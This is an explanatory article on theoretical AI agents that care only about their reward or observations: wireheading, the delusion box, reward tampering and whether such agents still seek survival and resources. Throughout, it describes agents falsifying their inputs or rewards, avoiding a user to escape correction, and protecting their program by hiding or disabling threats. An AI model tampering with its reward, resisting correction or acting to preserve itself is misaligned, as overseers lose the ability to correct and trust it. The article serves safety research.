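# Do agents that care only about their reward or observations still seek survival and resources?

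## Goals about the world and goals about one's own inputs

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal. The goal may concern the world, such as how many paperclips exist or how warm a room is, or only the agent's own inputs, such as the reading on a dial or a numerical score its designers send it. Theorists have predicted since the 2000s that capable agents will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and seek control over their surroundings, almost regardless of their final goals. But an agent that cares only about a dial's reading could alter the dial to show the reading it wants, and theorists disagree about whether it would still have any use for survival and resources afterwards.

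### The agent loop

The standard model is a loop. At each time step the agent takes an action, the action changes the state of the environment, and the environment sends something back. What comes back is the observation, meaning everything the agent receives in that step, including a reward number if there is one. That number is the reward signal, which can come apart from whatever the designers meant it to report. The agent never sees the state itself. All it has to go on is its history, the record of its own actions (a) and observations (o):

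h = a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ a₃ o₃ …

To this Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, add three parts. The agent has beliefs, which assign a probability to each of many hypotheses about how the environment works. It has a utility function u, which gives every complete history a score. And it has a policy π, a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. The ideal agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility:

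V(π) = E[u(h) | π]

This is the average score of the histories that might follow from the policy, each weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, is the special case where the score of a history is the sum of its rewards (r), with later ones counting for less:

u(h) = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as the same reward now. The agent's horizon is how far into the future it counts reward, and with what weight. Practical systems only approximate this model. In the model, saying that an agent "wants" something means only that plans that secure it score higher.

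### Why almost any goal seems to call for survival

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argues that a robot whose goal is to play chess will resist being switched off. It can't play chess once it is off, so plans in which it lets that happen score very badly. He argues that the robot will also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with nearly any goal, and that nothing in its chess goal would make it care whom it takes them from.

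*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the general claim instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Such aims are called convergent instrumental goals. He argues that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future has a reason to survive even if it doesn't fear death, because it can then act to make the goal more likely to be achieved. He also argues that mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including faster computation, backup systems and defences. Once self-replicating space probes exist, acquiring more resources would take so little effort that even a slight benefit would justify it.

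Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests a felt urge, and Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to call them unintended instrumental actions. Philosophers also dispute the general claim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its leading defences do not show that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

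The usual examples are Bostrom's agents, which make paperclips, count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate the digits of pi. These agents have world-state goals, which means that whether a goal is satisfied depends on the world outside the agent, not on what the agent observes. The paperclip maker has a reason to survive because there will be fewer paperclips if someone destroys it, and a false report of paperclips would not make up for the missing ones. An input-based goal is one whose satisfaction depends only on the agent's own observations or reward signal. An agent with such a goal doesn't have this reason to survive, so the argument that it would seek survival needs a different one.

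In the same lecture, Omohundro distinguishes goals about the world from goals about a robot's own record of it. He imagines that the chess robot has a register, a place in its memory that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is to make the register as big as possible, a small sub-program can increment the register without playing chess. He says the problem goes away if the utility function refers to what the designers want to happen in the world. He then argues that the robot would protect itself because a dead robot would not play chess. This argument applies to a robot that cares about chess, but it leaves open what a robot that cares about its register would do to stay switched on.

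### Three agents and one thermometer

For example, suppose designers want a room kept at 20 degrees and put an agent in charge of the heater. The agent sees the dial of a wall thermometer through a camera. If it uses the heater as intended, it keeps the room at 20 degrees for 90 out of 100 time steps, and the weather prevents it from doing so in the other 10. The agent could instead cover the dial with a strip of tape printed with "20". It would then be running the heater without knowing the temperature, and the room would be at 20 degrees for, say, 30 steps.

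The temperature agent values the temperature of the room. The reading agent values seeing 20 on the dial. The reward agent values points, and a separate program awards one point for each step in which it registers 20 degrees. The numbers are made up, but the order of preference does not depend on them.

| Agent | Score if it leaves the dial alone | Score if it tapes the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature agent | 90 | 30 |
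| Reading agent | 90 | 100 |
| Reward agent, if the program reads the same dial | 90 | 100 |
| Reward agent, if the program has its own sensor | 90 | 30 |

The temperature agent leaves the dial alone and has reason to stop anyone else from covering it, because tape would hide information from it and bring no benefit. The reading agent tapes the dial at once. The reward agent also tapes the dial if the program reads from it. If the program has its own sensor, taping the dial is counterproductive, and the agent does better to tamper with that sensor, the program, or the memory cell that holds the points. The demonstration program *AIXIjs* (2017) includes an example of this last kind of situation. One tile in a grid lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest whole number the software can safely handle, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than the agent could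 earn by playing normally.

All three agents could have the same camera and the same knowledge. The temperature agent cannot see the temperature directly and has to infer it from its history. That history includes its own actions, so an agent that remembers taping the dial can work out that the dial is no longer evidence of the temperature. In the notation above, the reading agent's utility function depends only on the observations (the o's), while the temperature agent's depends on the states, which the agent estimates from the whole history.

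Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove how strong the pull of the tape is for an agent of the input-based kind. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and assume that:

- a tampering action always yields the full reward of 1;
- honest actions yield, on average, at most some amount r that is less than 1;
- the tampering action is available in every state.

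Tampering forever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most any plan can be worth. One honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering is therefore better by at least 1 − r, whatever the value of γ, so even a patient agent has no reason to stay honest. If honest work earns 0.9 a step, the agent loses at least 0.1 with each honest step.

The proof assumes that tampering is always available, so nobody ever peels off the tape, repairs the dial or cuts the power. It shows that the agent prefers tampering to honest work when tampering is permanently safe, but not what the agent would do to make tampering safe.

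### Wireheading, and how it differs from exploiting a bad rule

Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, which means obtaining reward by taking over its source or channel instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The word goes back to experiments published in 1954 by James Olds and Peter Milner, who implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on a small current by pressing a lever. The rats pressed it repeatedly. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, gives a more dramatic version, now standard in writing on AI, in which the rats cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, lose all interest in food, water and sleep, and die early. For the electrified grid, he cites an account from 2012, not the original paper.

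The rats are a poor guide to whether such agents would seek survival. A rat that starves at the lever loses all its future stimulation, but nothing in the story suggests that it considered this loss. The agent in the formal model does consider it, because its score covers the whole history.

Wireheading is different from exploiting a badly written reward function. Suppose the thermostat's designers had awarded a point each time the room warms up to 20 degrees. The agent would repeatedly let the room cool and heat it again. Its readings would all be accurate, but the rule would be flawed. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) cites a real case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent found that it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. Designers can fix that with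 a better rule, but no rule about readings helps much when the agent controls the readings.

Researchers use these terms differently. Africa and Ting call any exploitation of a reward function "reward hacking" and count wireheading as one form of it, while Everitt and colleagues do not count gaming a bad reward rule as "reward tampering". For example, a robot given the task of grasping an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Africa and Ting list this as reward hacking, while an early version of the paper by Everitt and colleagues lists it as tampering with the input.

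The two habits need different resources. The boat still needs a course with targets on it, while a wireheading agent needs only its input channel and whatever keeps that channel working.

Africa and Ting also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using the grades the models gave themselves as the reward. On a summarising task, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and quality were both about 0.20. High grades were to be expected because the training reinforced them, but whether a model trained this way has reward as its goal is a separate question.

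### Where an agent can interfere

An agent that wants to feel successful without being successful can interfere in three places:

- Input tampering falsifies the observations or reward that reach the agent, while its goal and reasoning stay intact.
- Goal rewriting changes the agent's own goal or reward function so that it is easier to satisfy.
- Belief tampering changes the agent's own beliefs so that it expects or perceives success falsely.

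The tape is an example of input tampering, and so is the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations just before receiving them. Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s that could revise its own rules in search of discoveries, is an old example of goal rewriting. Its author, Douglas Lenat, sometimes found in the morning that it had started rating the avoidance of errors as highly as making discoveries, and had then met the new standard by doing nothing. Belief tampering resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would convince its user that life was going very well.

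A planning agent has little reason to rewrite its goal or falsify its beliefs, because it judges plans by the goal and beliefs it has now. Brian Tomasik (2014), in an essay he calls speculative, considers an agent that could edit its code to report maximal reward forever. If the agent judges the edit by its present goals for the world, it expects to stop pursuing them afterwards, so it avoids the edit and takes care not to make it by accident. Everitt and colleagues make the same argument about beliefs. The agent acts on what it now believes the future will be like, so it gains nothing by giving its later self false beliefs that make it content.

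This argument does not apply to input tampering. When the reading agent tapes the dial, it achieves its present goal. So does a reward agent that overwrites the program awarding its points, because it valued only the number of points, not the program's assessment. Neither agent has to be deceived in the ordinary sense. The reading agent can know that the room is cold, that the tape may come loose, and that the people in the room may soon check the heating.

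Opinions differ on what the agent would do about those people. Yampolskiy reports a belief that any system able to understand and change itself would take its counterfeit reward and never again be driven to do anything useful. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests instead that stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep seeking resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants just 32 paperclips and, after making them, goes on acquiring resources to check and recheck the count, because it gives up nothing it cares about by checking.

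Does an agent that can give itself perfect inputs still want to survive so that it keeps receiving them? Does it still want more resources when the dial already reads 20, the best possible reading?

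## The delusion box and the agents that would use it

The tape in the thermometer example hides a single dial. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the computer scientists Ring and Orseau modelled the general case, in which an agent can replace anything it observes with anything it likes, and asked which kinds of agent would do so. In the first half of the paper, they assumed that nothing could destroy the agent or alter its program.

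### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the environment of the agent loop into two parts. The inner environment is the world in the ordinary sense. The delusion box stands between that world and the agent. At each step the inner environment produces an observation, oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result:

o = d(oᵉ)

The agent chooses d. Each of its actions combines a program for the box to run with an ordinary action, such as moving an arm, for the inner environment. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged. In the thermometer example, the tape corresponds to a program that returns "20" whatever the dial shows, and turning up the heater is an ordinary action.

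The inner environment cannot read or change the program in the box, so nothing in that environment can undo the box's changes to the agent's observations. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, and has to discover the box by experiment. Ring and Orseau write P(DB) for the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. They assume the agent has explored enough to raise this probability as high as their arguments need.

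They base their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler environments count for more, and it discards programs that conflict with its history. No real computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is useful as a limiting case because if an agent that reasons this well still chooses the box, better reasoning will not prevent that choice.

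### Four agents

The four agents in the model reason in the same way and differ only in their utility functions and horizons.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number in each observation, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, all equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet a set condition, which can happen only once | All steps, each worth half as much as the one before |
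| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | The next m steps, all equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which is higher the less probable its history was at the outset | Only the step m steps ahead |

In the last row, ρ(h) is the combined starting weight of all the environments that fit the history h. An observation that rules out many environments makes ρ(h) smaller, so the agent gains utility by learning. It cares only about how much it will know at one future date.

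### Why three of them use the box

Statement 1 in the paper is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. The argument compares the average reward per step of two plans. Let P stand for P(DB), and let r be the average reward the agent earns when the world has a box but the agent doesn't use it.

- If the agent programs the box to show a reward of 1, it gets 1 at every step provided that the box exists. The plan is worth at least P.
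- If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r in a world with a box. Ring and Orseau generously allow it the full reward of 1 in a world without one. The plan is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which equals 1 − P(1 − r).

Using the box is therefore better once

P > 1 − P(1 − r)

P(2 − r) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 a step, the agent uses the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, but at 0.9 a step it has to be 91% sure. The threshold reaches 100% only when honest work earns the maximum, so the box attracts any agent whose honest reward is sometimes below that.

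These figures are the latest points at which the agent would switch. If honest work instead earns r whether or not there is a box, the honest plan is worth r, and the agent switches as soon as P exceeds r, which is at 50% and 90% in the two cases.

Statement 2 makes the same claim about the goal-seeking agent, which needs much less confidence that a box exists. Suppose three observations would satisfy its goal, and producing them honestly takes ten actions. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so forged success is worth 2⁻³, or 1/8, and honest success is worth 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The forgery is worth 128 times as much, so the agent prefers it if the probability of a box is above 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. In general, the threshold is 2^(f − h), where f is the length of the forged string and h is the length of the honest route.

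The threshold is this low mainly because the agent is so impatient. If each step of delay reduced the value of success by only 1%, the agent would have to be about 93% sure (0.99⁷). The argument also gives the agent no reason to forge anything if the honest route is as short as the forged string.

Statement 3 concerns the prediction-seeking agent. Each wrong prediction lets it discard at least half the weight of the remaining environments, so it makes roughly n mistakes before it settles on a hypothesis with a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The hypothesis that the world contains a box covers many possible worlds, so it starts with more weight than any one of them. If all the worlds with a box have a combined weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and the actual world has a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the agent would be convinced that the box exists after about 10 mistakes, but would need about 200 to learn how the world behind it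 works. It can avoid the other 190 by programming the box to show it the same thing forever.

Using the box has different side effects for the three agents. The reward is only one part of what the reinforcement-learning agent observes, so it can falsify the reward and leave its other observations intact. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and receive information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer observe the world. This does them no harm while they are immortal, but it matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's program.

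### Why the knowledge-seeker declines

According to Statement 4, the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". It might try the box, because it would learn something by finding out that the box exists. But the agent wrote the program that the box runs, so it already knows what the output will be and can't use it to rule out any more possible worlds. The most it can learn from the box is that its world contains one. It could find out which of the worlds with a box it is in by observing the inner environment, but it loses those observations while it uses the box. The statement covers only a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment. Ring and Orseau expect similar behavior from the version that has to learn about its environment.

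None of the four utility functions refers to anything outside the agent's history, so a goal that concerns only inputs doesn't always lead an agent to forge them. An agent can supply itself with rewards, signs of success and easily predicted observations, but not with information it doesn't already have.

The knowledge-seeking agent may, however, be able to supply itself with noise. Hibbard points out that the argument for Statement 4 holds only if the box cannot generate random observations. The agent's utility function rewards such observations because they are improbable, although they carry no information about the world. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that this kind of agent, which it calls entropy-seeking, gets distracted by noise. In an experiment in *AIXIjs*, entropy-seeking agents in a grid with a source of noise became fixated on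 the noise and stopped exploring. An agent that valued information gain, meaning how much an observation changes its beliefs, explored normally.

### How strong the arguments are

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with proofs. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard agrees that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". The mathematics of such agents was also unfinished. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives what its authors believe is the first rigorous treatment of these agents with a general class of utility functions.

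The comparison behind Statement 1 is easy to check, but the assumption that the agent will explore until it is nearly sure of the box is less certain. In another *AIXIjs* experiment, the agent began with a strong but false belief that the squares next to it were traps. It lost 1 point a step by waiting in the corner but would lose 5 points a step forever in a trap, so it never moved to check, and an agent like this would never discover a delusion box.

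The *AIXIjs* demonstration of wireheading shows an agent that does find one. The agent, which plans six steps ahead, begins by searching the grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Once the tile that lets it alter its own sensors is within six steps, it abandons the search and heads straight for that tile. It then stops doing anything useful, because every action now brings the maximum reward. This is what Statement 1 predicts, but the program's author put the tile there to illustrate the point. Nothing in the grid could undo the change, so the agent's idleness does not show how it would respond to a threat to its new reward.

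Ring and Orseau's agents plan perfectly, but trained agents can fail for other reasons. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on small grid puzzles and gave them three "needs" that grew over time. The agents earned reward for relieving the needs and for solving the puzzle. In some runs, they also had an action that reset all the needs to zero. An attempt that left the puzzle unsolved could earn at most 0.75, however often the agent used the reset. For every layout he checked with the reset action, Metoyer calculated that the best plan solved the puzzle, used the reset once or twice, and was worth at least 1.46.

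The agents did not learn this plan. In a puzzle that required finding a key and unlocking a door, they succeeded in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action and in only 2 of 80 with it. Their choices remained close to random, so they hadn't learned to favor the reset either. In one version of the puzzle, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run. These agents failed to learn the behavior that would have earned the most reward, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent abandons its task because the box gives more reward. Metoyer's result therefore does not confirm Statement 1, even though the task goes undone in both cases.

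### Goals that point past the input

One response is to deny the agent access to the box. Africa and Ting argue that wireheading calls for systems in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it. Other designs let the agent access the box but change what it wants.

Hibbard's proposal is the model-based utility function. The agent first uses its actions and observations to infer a model of the environment. It then calculates utility from what the model implies about the state of the world:

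u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z)

Here z is one possible sequence of hidden states. The agent scores each sequence, weights the score by how probable the sequence is given everything the agent has done and observed, and adds up the results. Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. He cares whether his dogs are happy, and when he can't see or hear them, he infers that they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film doesn't change his view of the real world, because he knows it is a film. The temperature agent in the thermometer example works the same way.

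One of his worked examples has a hidden switch that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the switch's next value. If it watches the switch, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the delusion box on, it sees only what it has told the box to show, loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. In his other example, the agent must infer a variable it never sees, and using the box reduces its accuracy from 99% to 50%.

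Hibbard says his result is consistent with Ring and Orseau's, because the agents in their arguments calculate utility from observations alone, whereas his also take account of their own actions. He acknowledges that he demonstrates the method with examples and does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He also acknowledges that it requires a partly unpredictable world. In a fully predictable one, an agent that had learned an accurate model would need no further observations, so it would have no reason to keep its observations accurate. Another limit he acknowledges is that designers must describe the goal before the agent has built its model. If they write "John Smith is healthy", the agent must then find something in its model that matches both John Smith and health, and if it finds nothing, it fails or keeps looking.

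The agent's model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replies that an agent with a bad model would fail in simpler ways first. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Everitt and Hutter (2016) generalize the argument in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the state of the world into the delusion, meaning whatever the agent has done to its own sensors, and the inner state, meaning everything else. If the agent's utility depends only on the inner state, it gains nothing from the delusion.

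They also show that basing utility on the state of the world is not enough. A sensor's reading is part of that state, so the utility function can still assign maximum utility to a sensor stuck on its highest reading. It also matters which part of the model the goal refers to.

Such a goal is hard to write by hand, especially if the agent's model is a neural network that its designers can't interpret. Everitt and Hutter therefore suggest that the agent learn its utility function from rewards, with a restriction on its actions. It may take an action only if the rewards it would then expect to see match those it would expect from its beliefs about the true utility function. A chess agent that fixed its sensor at "win" would break this rule, because it would be certain to see a win without being certain that it had won. They tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states. An ordinary reward-maximising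 agent always chose a state with a forged reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states whose rewards were not forged. Their theory and test cover only a single action, and they leave longer sequences to future work.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

An agent that cannot gain by falsifying the evidence might still rewrite the program that turns evidence into reward. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and call its solution current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. The agent predicts how the world would develop under each plan and scores every future state with its current reward function, even if that function will have been replaced by then. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

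Let R₁ be today's reward function, R₂ tomorrow's and so on, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the states of the world on those days. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises

R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …

A current-RF agent maximises

R₁(s₁) + R₁(s₂) + R₁(s₃) + …

If the agent rewrites tomorrow's reward function, R₂, to give everything the maximum reward, the first sum goes up but the second doesn't, because it doesn't include R₂. The current-RF agent's goal is its present reward function, so it has the usual reason not to rewrite that function.

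Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid that contains rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds moved to a goal area, but the program rewards rocks by mistake. A human user will correct the mistake if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between +1 and −1.

- The ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds.
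- A current-RF agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later behaviour avoids the tiles and also avoids the user. It goes on collecting rocks.
- A current-RF agent that plans as if its present function will govern all its later actions neither touches the tiles nor avoids the user. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

The agent that avoids the user does not seek false reward, but it protects its goal by resisting correction. Goal preservation is one of the convergent instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

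Current-RF optimisation does not stop an agent from falsifying its observations. If the present rule is "one point when the dial shows 20", the tape scores a point today and will score one tomorrow under the same rule. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect stick pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. Here Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's approach, so that the reward depends on where the agent believes the diamonds are, not on what the camera shows. The two methods work together:

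| What the agent maximises | Reason to falsify observations? | Reason to rewrite the reward function? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward received, based on observations | Yes | Yes |
| Present reward function, applied to observations | Yes | No |
| Reward received, based on the agent's beliefs about the world | No | Yes |
| Present reward function, applied to the agent's beliefs about the world | No | No |

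A "yes" means the agent may have such a reason, depending on the environment. Each "no" assumes that the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, that the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it is making progress, and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The last assumption fails, for example, if people can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

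### What the cured agent wants

An agent that leaves the box alone for these reasons has a world-state goal, so the original arguments for survival and resources apply to it. In the thermometer example, the temperature agent still misses its goal on some steps because of the weather. Tape cannot prevent those misses, but a stronger heater, better insulation or a spare power supply might. The agent also has to stay switched on to use them.

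Hibbard suggests that a model-based utility function may also lead an agent to improve its ability to observe the world, because better estimates bring higher utility. In his example of the hidden switch, an instrument that could predict the random changes would raise the agent's average utility from 0.875 to 1. Everitt and colleagues see a similar danger in agents that learn their goals from people, which might forcefully interrogate their users to find out what they want.

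In his book, Hibbard discusses Omohundro's argument about resources. He thinks that even an agent that only wants to win at chess might dismantle the world for material to build itself a larger chess brain. As a small example of the value of control, he describes a program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello. The program improved greatly when he made it consider how many moves it had compared with its opponent. After that, nobody in his department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves.

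Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four agents that the box does not divert from its purpose. Hibbard objects that it is still "susceptible to the unintended instrumental actions". More sensors, energy and computing power would help it learn, and its utility function gives no weight to the people it might take them from. Hibbard proposes adding that weight, so that futures in which the agent spies on or manipulates people score badly.

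## What changes when the self-deceiving agent can be destroyed

The agents in the first half of Ring and Orseau's paper risk nothing by using the delusion box, because nothing can harm them. In the second half, Ring and Orseau put the agent's own program inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An agent that forges its reward then has a reason to protect its program.

### A program stored in the world

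The agent's program is now text in the inner environment. A machine outside the environment reads the text and runs it infinitely fast. Each of the agent's actions now consists of the instructions for the box, the ordinary action, and the text of the program the agent would like to be at the next step. The environment can store that text or replace it with something else, and the machine then runs whatever was stored. Each observation comes with a copy of the stored text. The box does not alter this copy, so the agent cannot deceive itself about whether its program has changed.

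An agent dies in this model when a different program replaces its own. In the companion paper *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the environment could read the agent's program but not change it. The agent could still die there by rewriting itself into something that no longer pursued its goal. In this model, the environment can also change the program, so it can kill the agent too.

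When the agent plans, it works out which program would be in place in each possible future and what that program would do, then scores the result with its current utility function.

### How a forged reward becomes a measure of survival

Ring and Orseau add a fifth agent for comparison. The survival agent scores 1 at each step in which its program is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. Like the reinforcement-learning agent, it counts the next m steps equally. It doesn't care about reward, and it has no reason to use the box unless the environment would rewrite its program if it didn't.

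Statement 6 is that, under certain conditions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. The environment can store only two programs, the original and a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same ordinary action, always asks to remain a simpleton, and sets the box to output 0. The argument then runs as follows:

1. While the original program is in place, it can set the box to show a reward of 1. This costs nothing, because the agent can program the box and take an ordinary action in the same step.
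2. No reward is higher than 1, so the optimal agent always does this. If the program is intact, the reward is 1.
3. If the simpleton is in place, the reward is 0.
4. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, which is also when the survival agent scores 1.
5. Both agents count the same number of future steps, so the same behaviour is best for both.

The survival agent doesn't need the forged reward, but it loses nothing by forging it. The argument also omits a one-step delay. The reward depends on the program that acted just before it, while the survival agent's score depends on the current program. This difference hardly matters over a long horizon.

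In the thermometer example, the reward agent at first had to attend to things such as the heater, the weather and its own safety. Once it has forged its reward, the room's temperature no longer affects its score, and only being reprogrammed can still change it. The agent no longer has a reason to do its job, but it still has a reason to survive, because only its original program will keep forging the reward.

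### Where the two agents part

The result depends heavily on what the replacement program would do. Suppose the environment could replace the agent's program with one that only kept the reward at 1. The survival agent would score 0 from then on, but the reward agent would lose nothing, because its utility depends only on the rewards, whichever program obtains them.

Orseau and Ring's companion paper introduced a thought experiment, the Simpleton Gambit, that separates the two agents in this way. According to *Simpleton Gambit*, an entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, an agent is offered more reward than it could get in any other way if it makes itself unable to act afterwards. A utility-maximising agent accepts. The entry adds that an agent that wrongly believes it has received such an offer ends up with very little, because it can no longer act.

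An agent that already receives the maximum reward at every step cannot be tempted by a larger one, but it can be tempted by a safer one. Suppose that both agents look 100 steps ahead and that, as things stand, each step carries a 1% chance that the environment replaces them for good with a simpleton. They can stay as they are or accept one of two new programs:

| Choice | Reward agent's expected score | Survival agent's expected score |
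|---|---|---|
| Keep the original program, with a 1% risk at each step | 63 | 63 |
| Become a better program that also forges the reward, with a 0.1% risk at each step | 95 | 0 |
| Become an inert program whose reward stays at 1 for all 100 steps | 100 | 0 |

The reward agent would choose to become the inert program, while the survival agent would refuse both offers. So when there is more than one possible replacement, the reward agent protects its stream of reward, and protects its program only as far as the stream depends on that program. That could make it easier to upgrade or bribe than a survival agent. It would still resist any replacement that it expected to stop the forgery.

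Statement 6 also holds only if the reward falls when the program is lost. Here it falls from 1 to 0. But the value an agent places on death depends on the scale of its rewards, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found that changing that scale can radically change the agent's behaviour.

### Learning what is deadly

The optimal agent in Statement 6 knows exactly how its environment works. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that an agent that has to learn this will behave similarly, and that the two should be identical in the limit. They do not prove this, and there is some reason to doubt it, because a learning survival agent "will stop exploring in some environments" (Statement 5).

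In the paper's example, the environment allows two actions. Action 1 is safe. After action 0, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this rule is probable enough, it never tries action 0 again, so it never finds out if the environment changes after the last trial.

For example, suppose opening a certain door trips a faulty switch that briefly wipes the agent's program. Someone later fixes the switch and leaves a backup copy of the program behind the door. The agent still avoids the door, even though it is now safe to open, so it never finds the copy that could have saved it from other dangers.

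A learning reward agent could make the same mistake before it discovered the box. It might also explore different things from a survival agent, because at first it is looking for reward. The two could then form different beliefs about what is dangerous and behave differently, even where perfectly informed versions would act alike. The example is also a mild case, because the environment restores the program. An agent cannot learn from its permanent deletion, so it would have to infer that danger from other evidence.

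Agents modelled on AIXI may be especially bad at protecting themselves. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXI's learning method treats the agent as separate from the world, connected to it only by inputs and outputs. A real agent is a physical object that its surroundings can drastically alter. One symptom the essay lists is "immortalism", the agent's failure to recognise that it can die. An agent with this flaw could forge its reward perfectly and still not protect itself.

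Ring and Orseau's model deals with part of this problem, since the program is in the world and the agent observes it. But the machine that runs the program is outside the world, where nothing can damage it or cut its power. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), the follow-up, removes the outside machine and has the environment perform all the agent's computations.

### Forging success without going blind

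Statement 6 assumes that the agent still receives true information alongside the forged reward. The optimal agent could do without this information, because it knows its environment completely and could calculate when a threat would arrive and when to act. A learning agent lacks that knowledge, so it has to watch for threats.

The reward agent can still watch for threats because it has falsified only its reward. It can even still see, as ordinary information, what its reward would have been. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents lose sight of their real surroundings when they use the box, so they cannot see a threat coming.

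An agent whose goal refers to more of its observation has to hide more from itself. The reading agent's tape covers only the dial, so the agent can still watch the door through its camera. If its goal required the whole camera image to look a certain way, it would have to cover the lens.

Ring and Orseau see two likely outcomes for the goal-seeking agent. It may look for a "safe state" in the inner environment, where it can use the box for long enough. It could reach such a state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Or it may pursue its goal without the box and continue to see the inner environment as it is, unless this is so dangerous that the box is the better choice.

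The three routes to safety would affect people very differently. An agent that hides might need only a place where nobody looks. One that negotiates has to offer something and trust the other side to keep the bargain while the agent cannot see. Eliminating threats could mean disabling whoever can rewrite the program. The model doesn't predict which route an agent would take, since that depends on the resources each one takes and how likely it is to work. Whichever route it takes, a blind agent has to deal in advance with threats that a sighted agent could handle as they came, which may require more resources.

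The prediction-seeking agent has a harder problem. In its case, the simpleton sets the box to pass on the true observations unchanged. If the world is complex, an agent that turns into the simpleton will make many wrong predictions, so it has a reason to keep its program. But it has to observe the world to learn what threatens the program, and doing so may be dangerous and leads to the prediction errors it wants to avoid. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and suspect that the agent will find the box appealing anyway.

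The dilemma is milder for an agent with a long horizon. Suppose it looks 1,000 steps ahead and expects to get half its predictions wrong if the simpleton takes over. Losing its program now would mean losing about 500 points. Looking at the world for one step sacrifices at most 1 point, so it is worth doing if it lowers the chance of losing the program by more than 0.2 percentage points.

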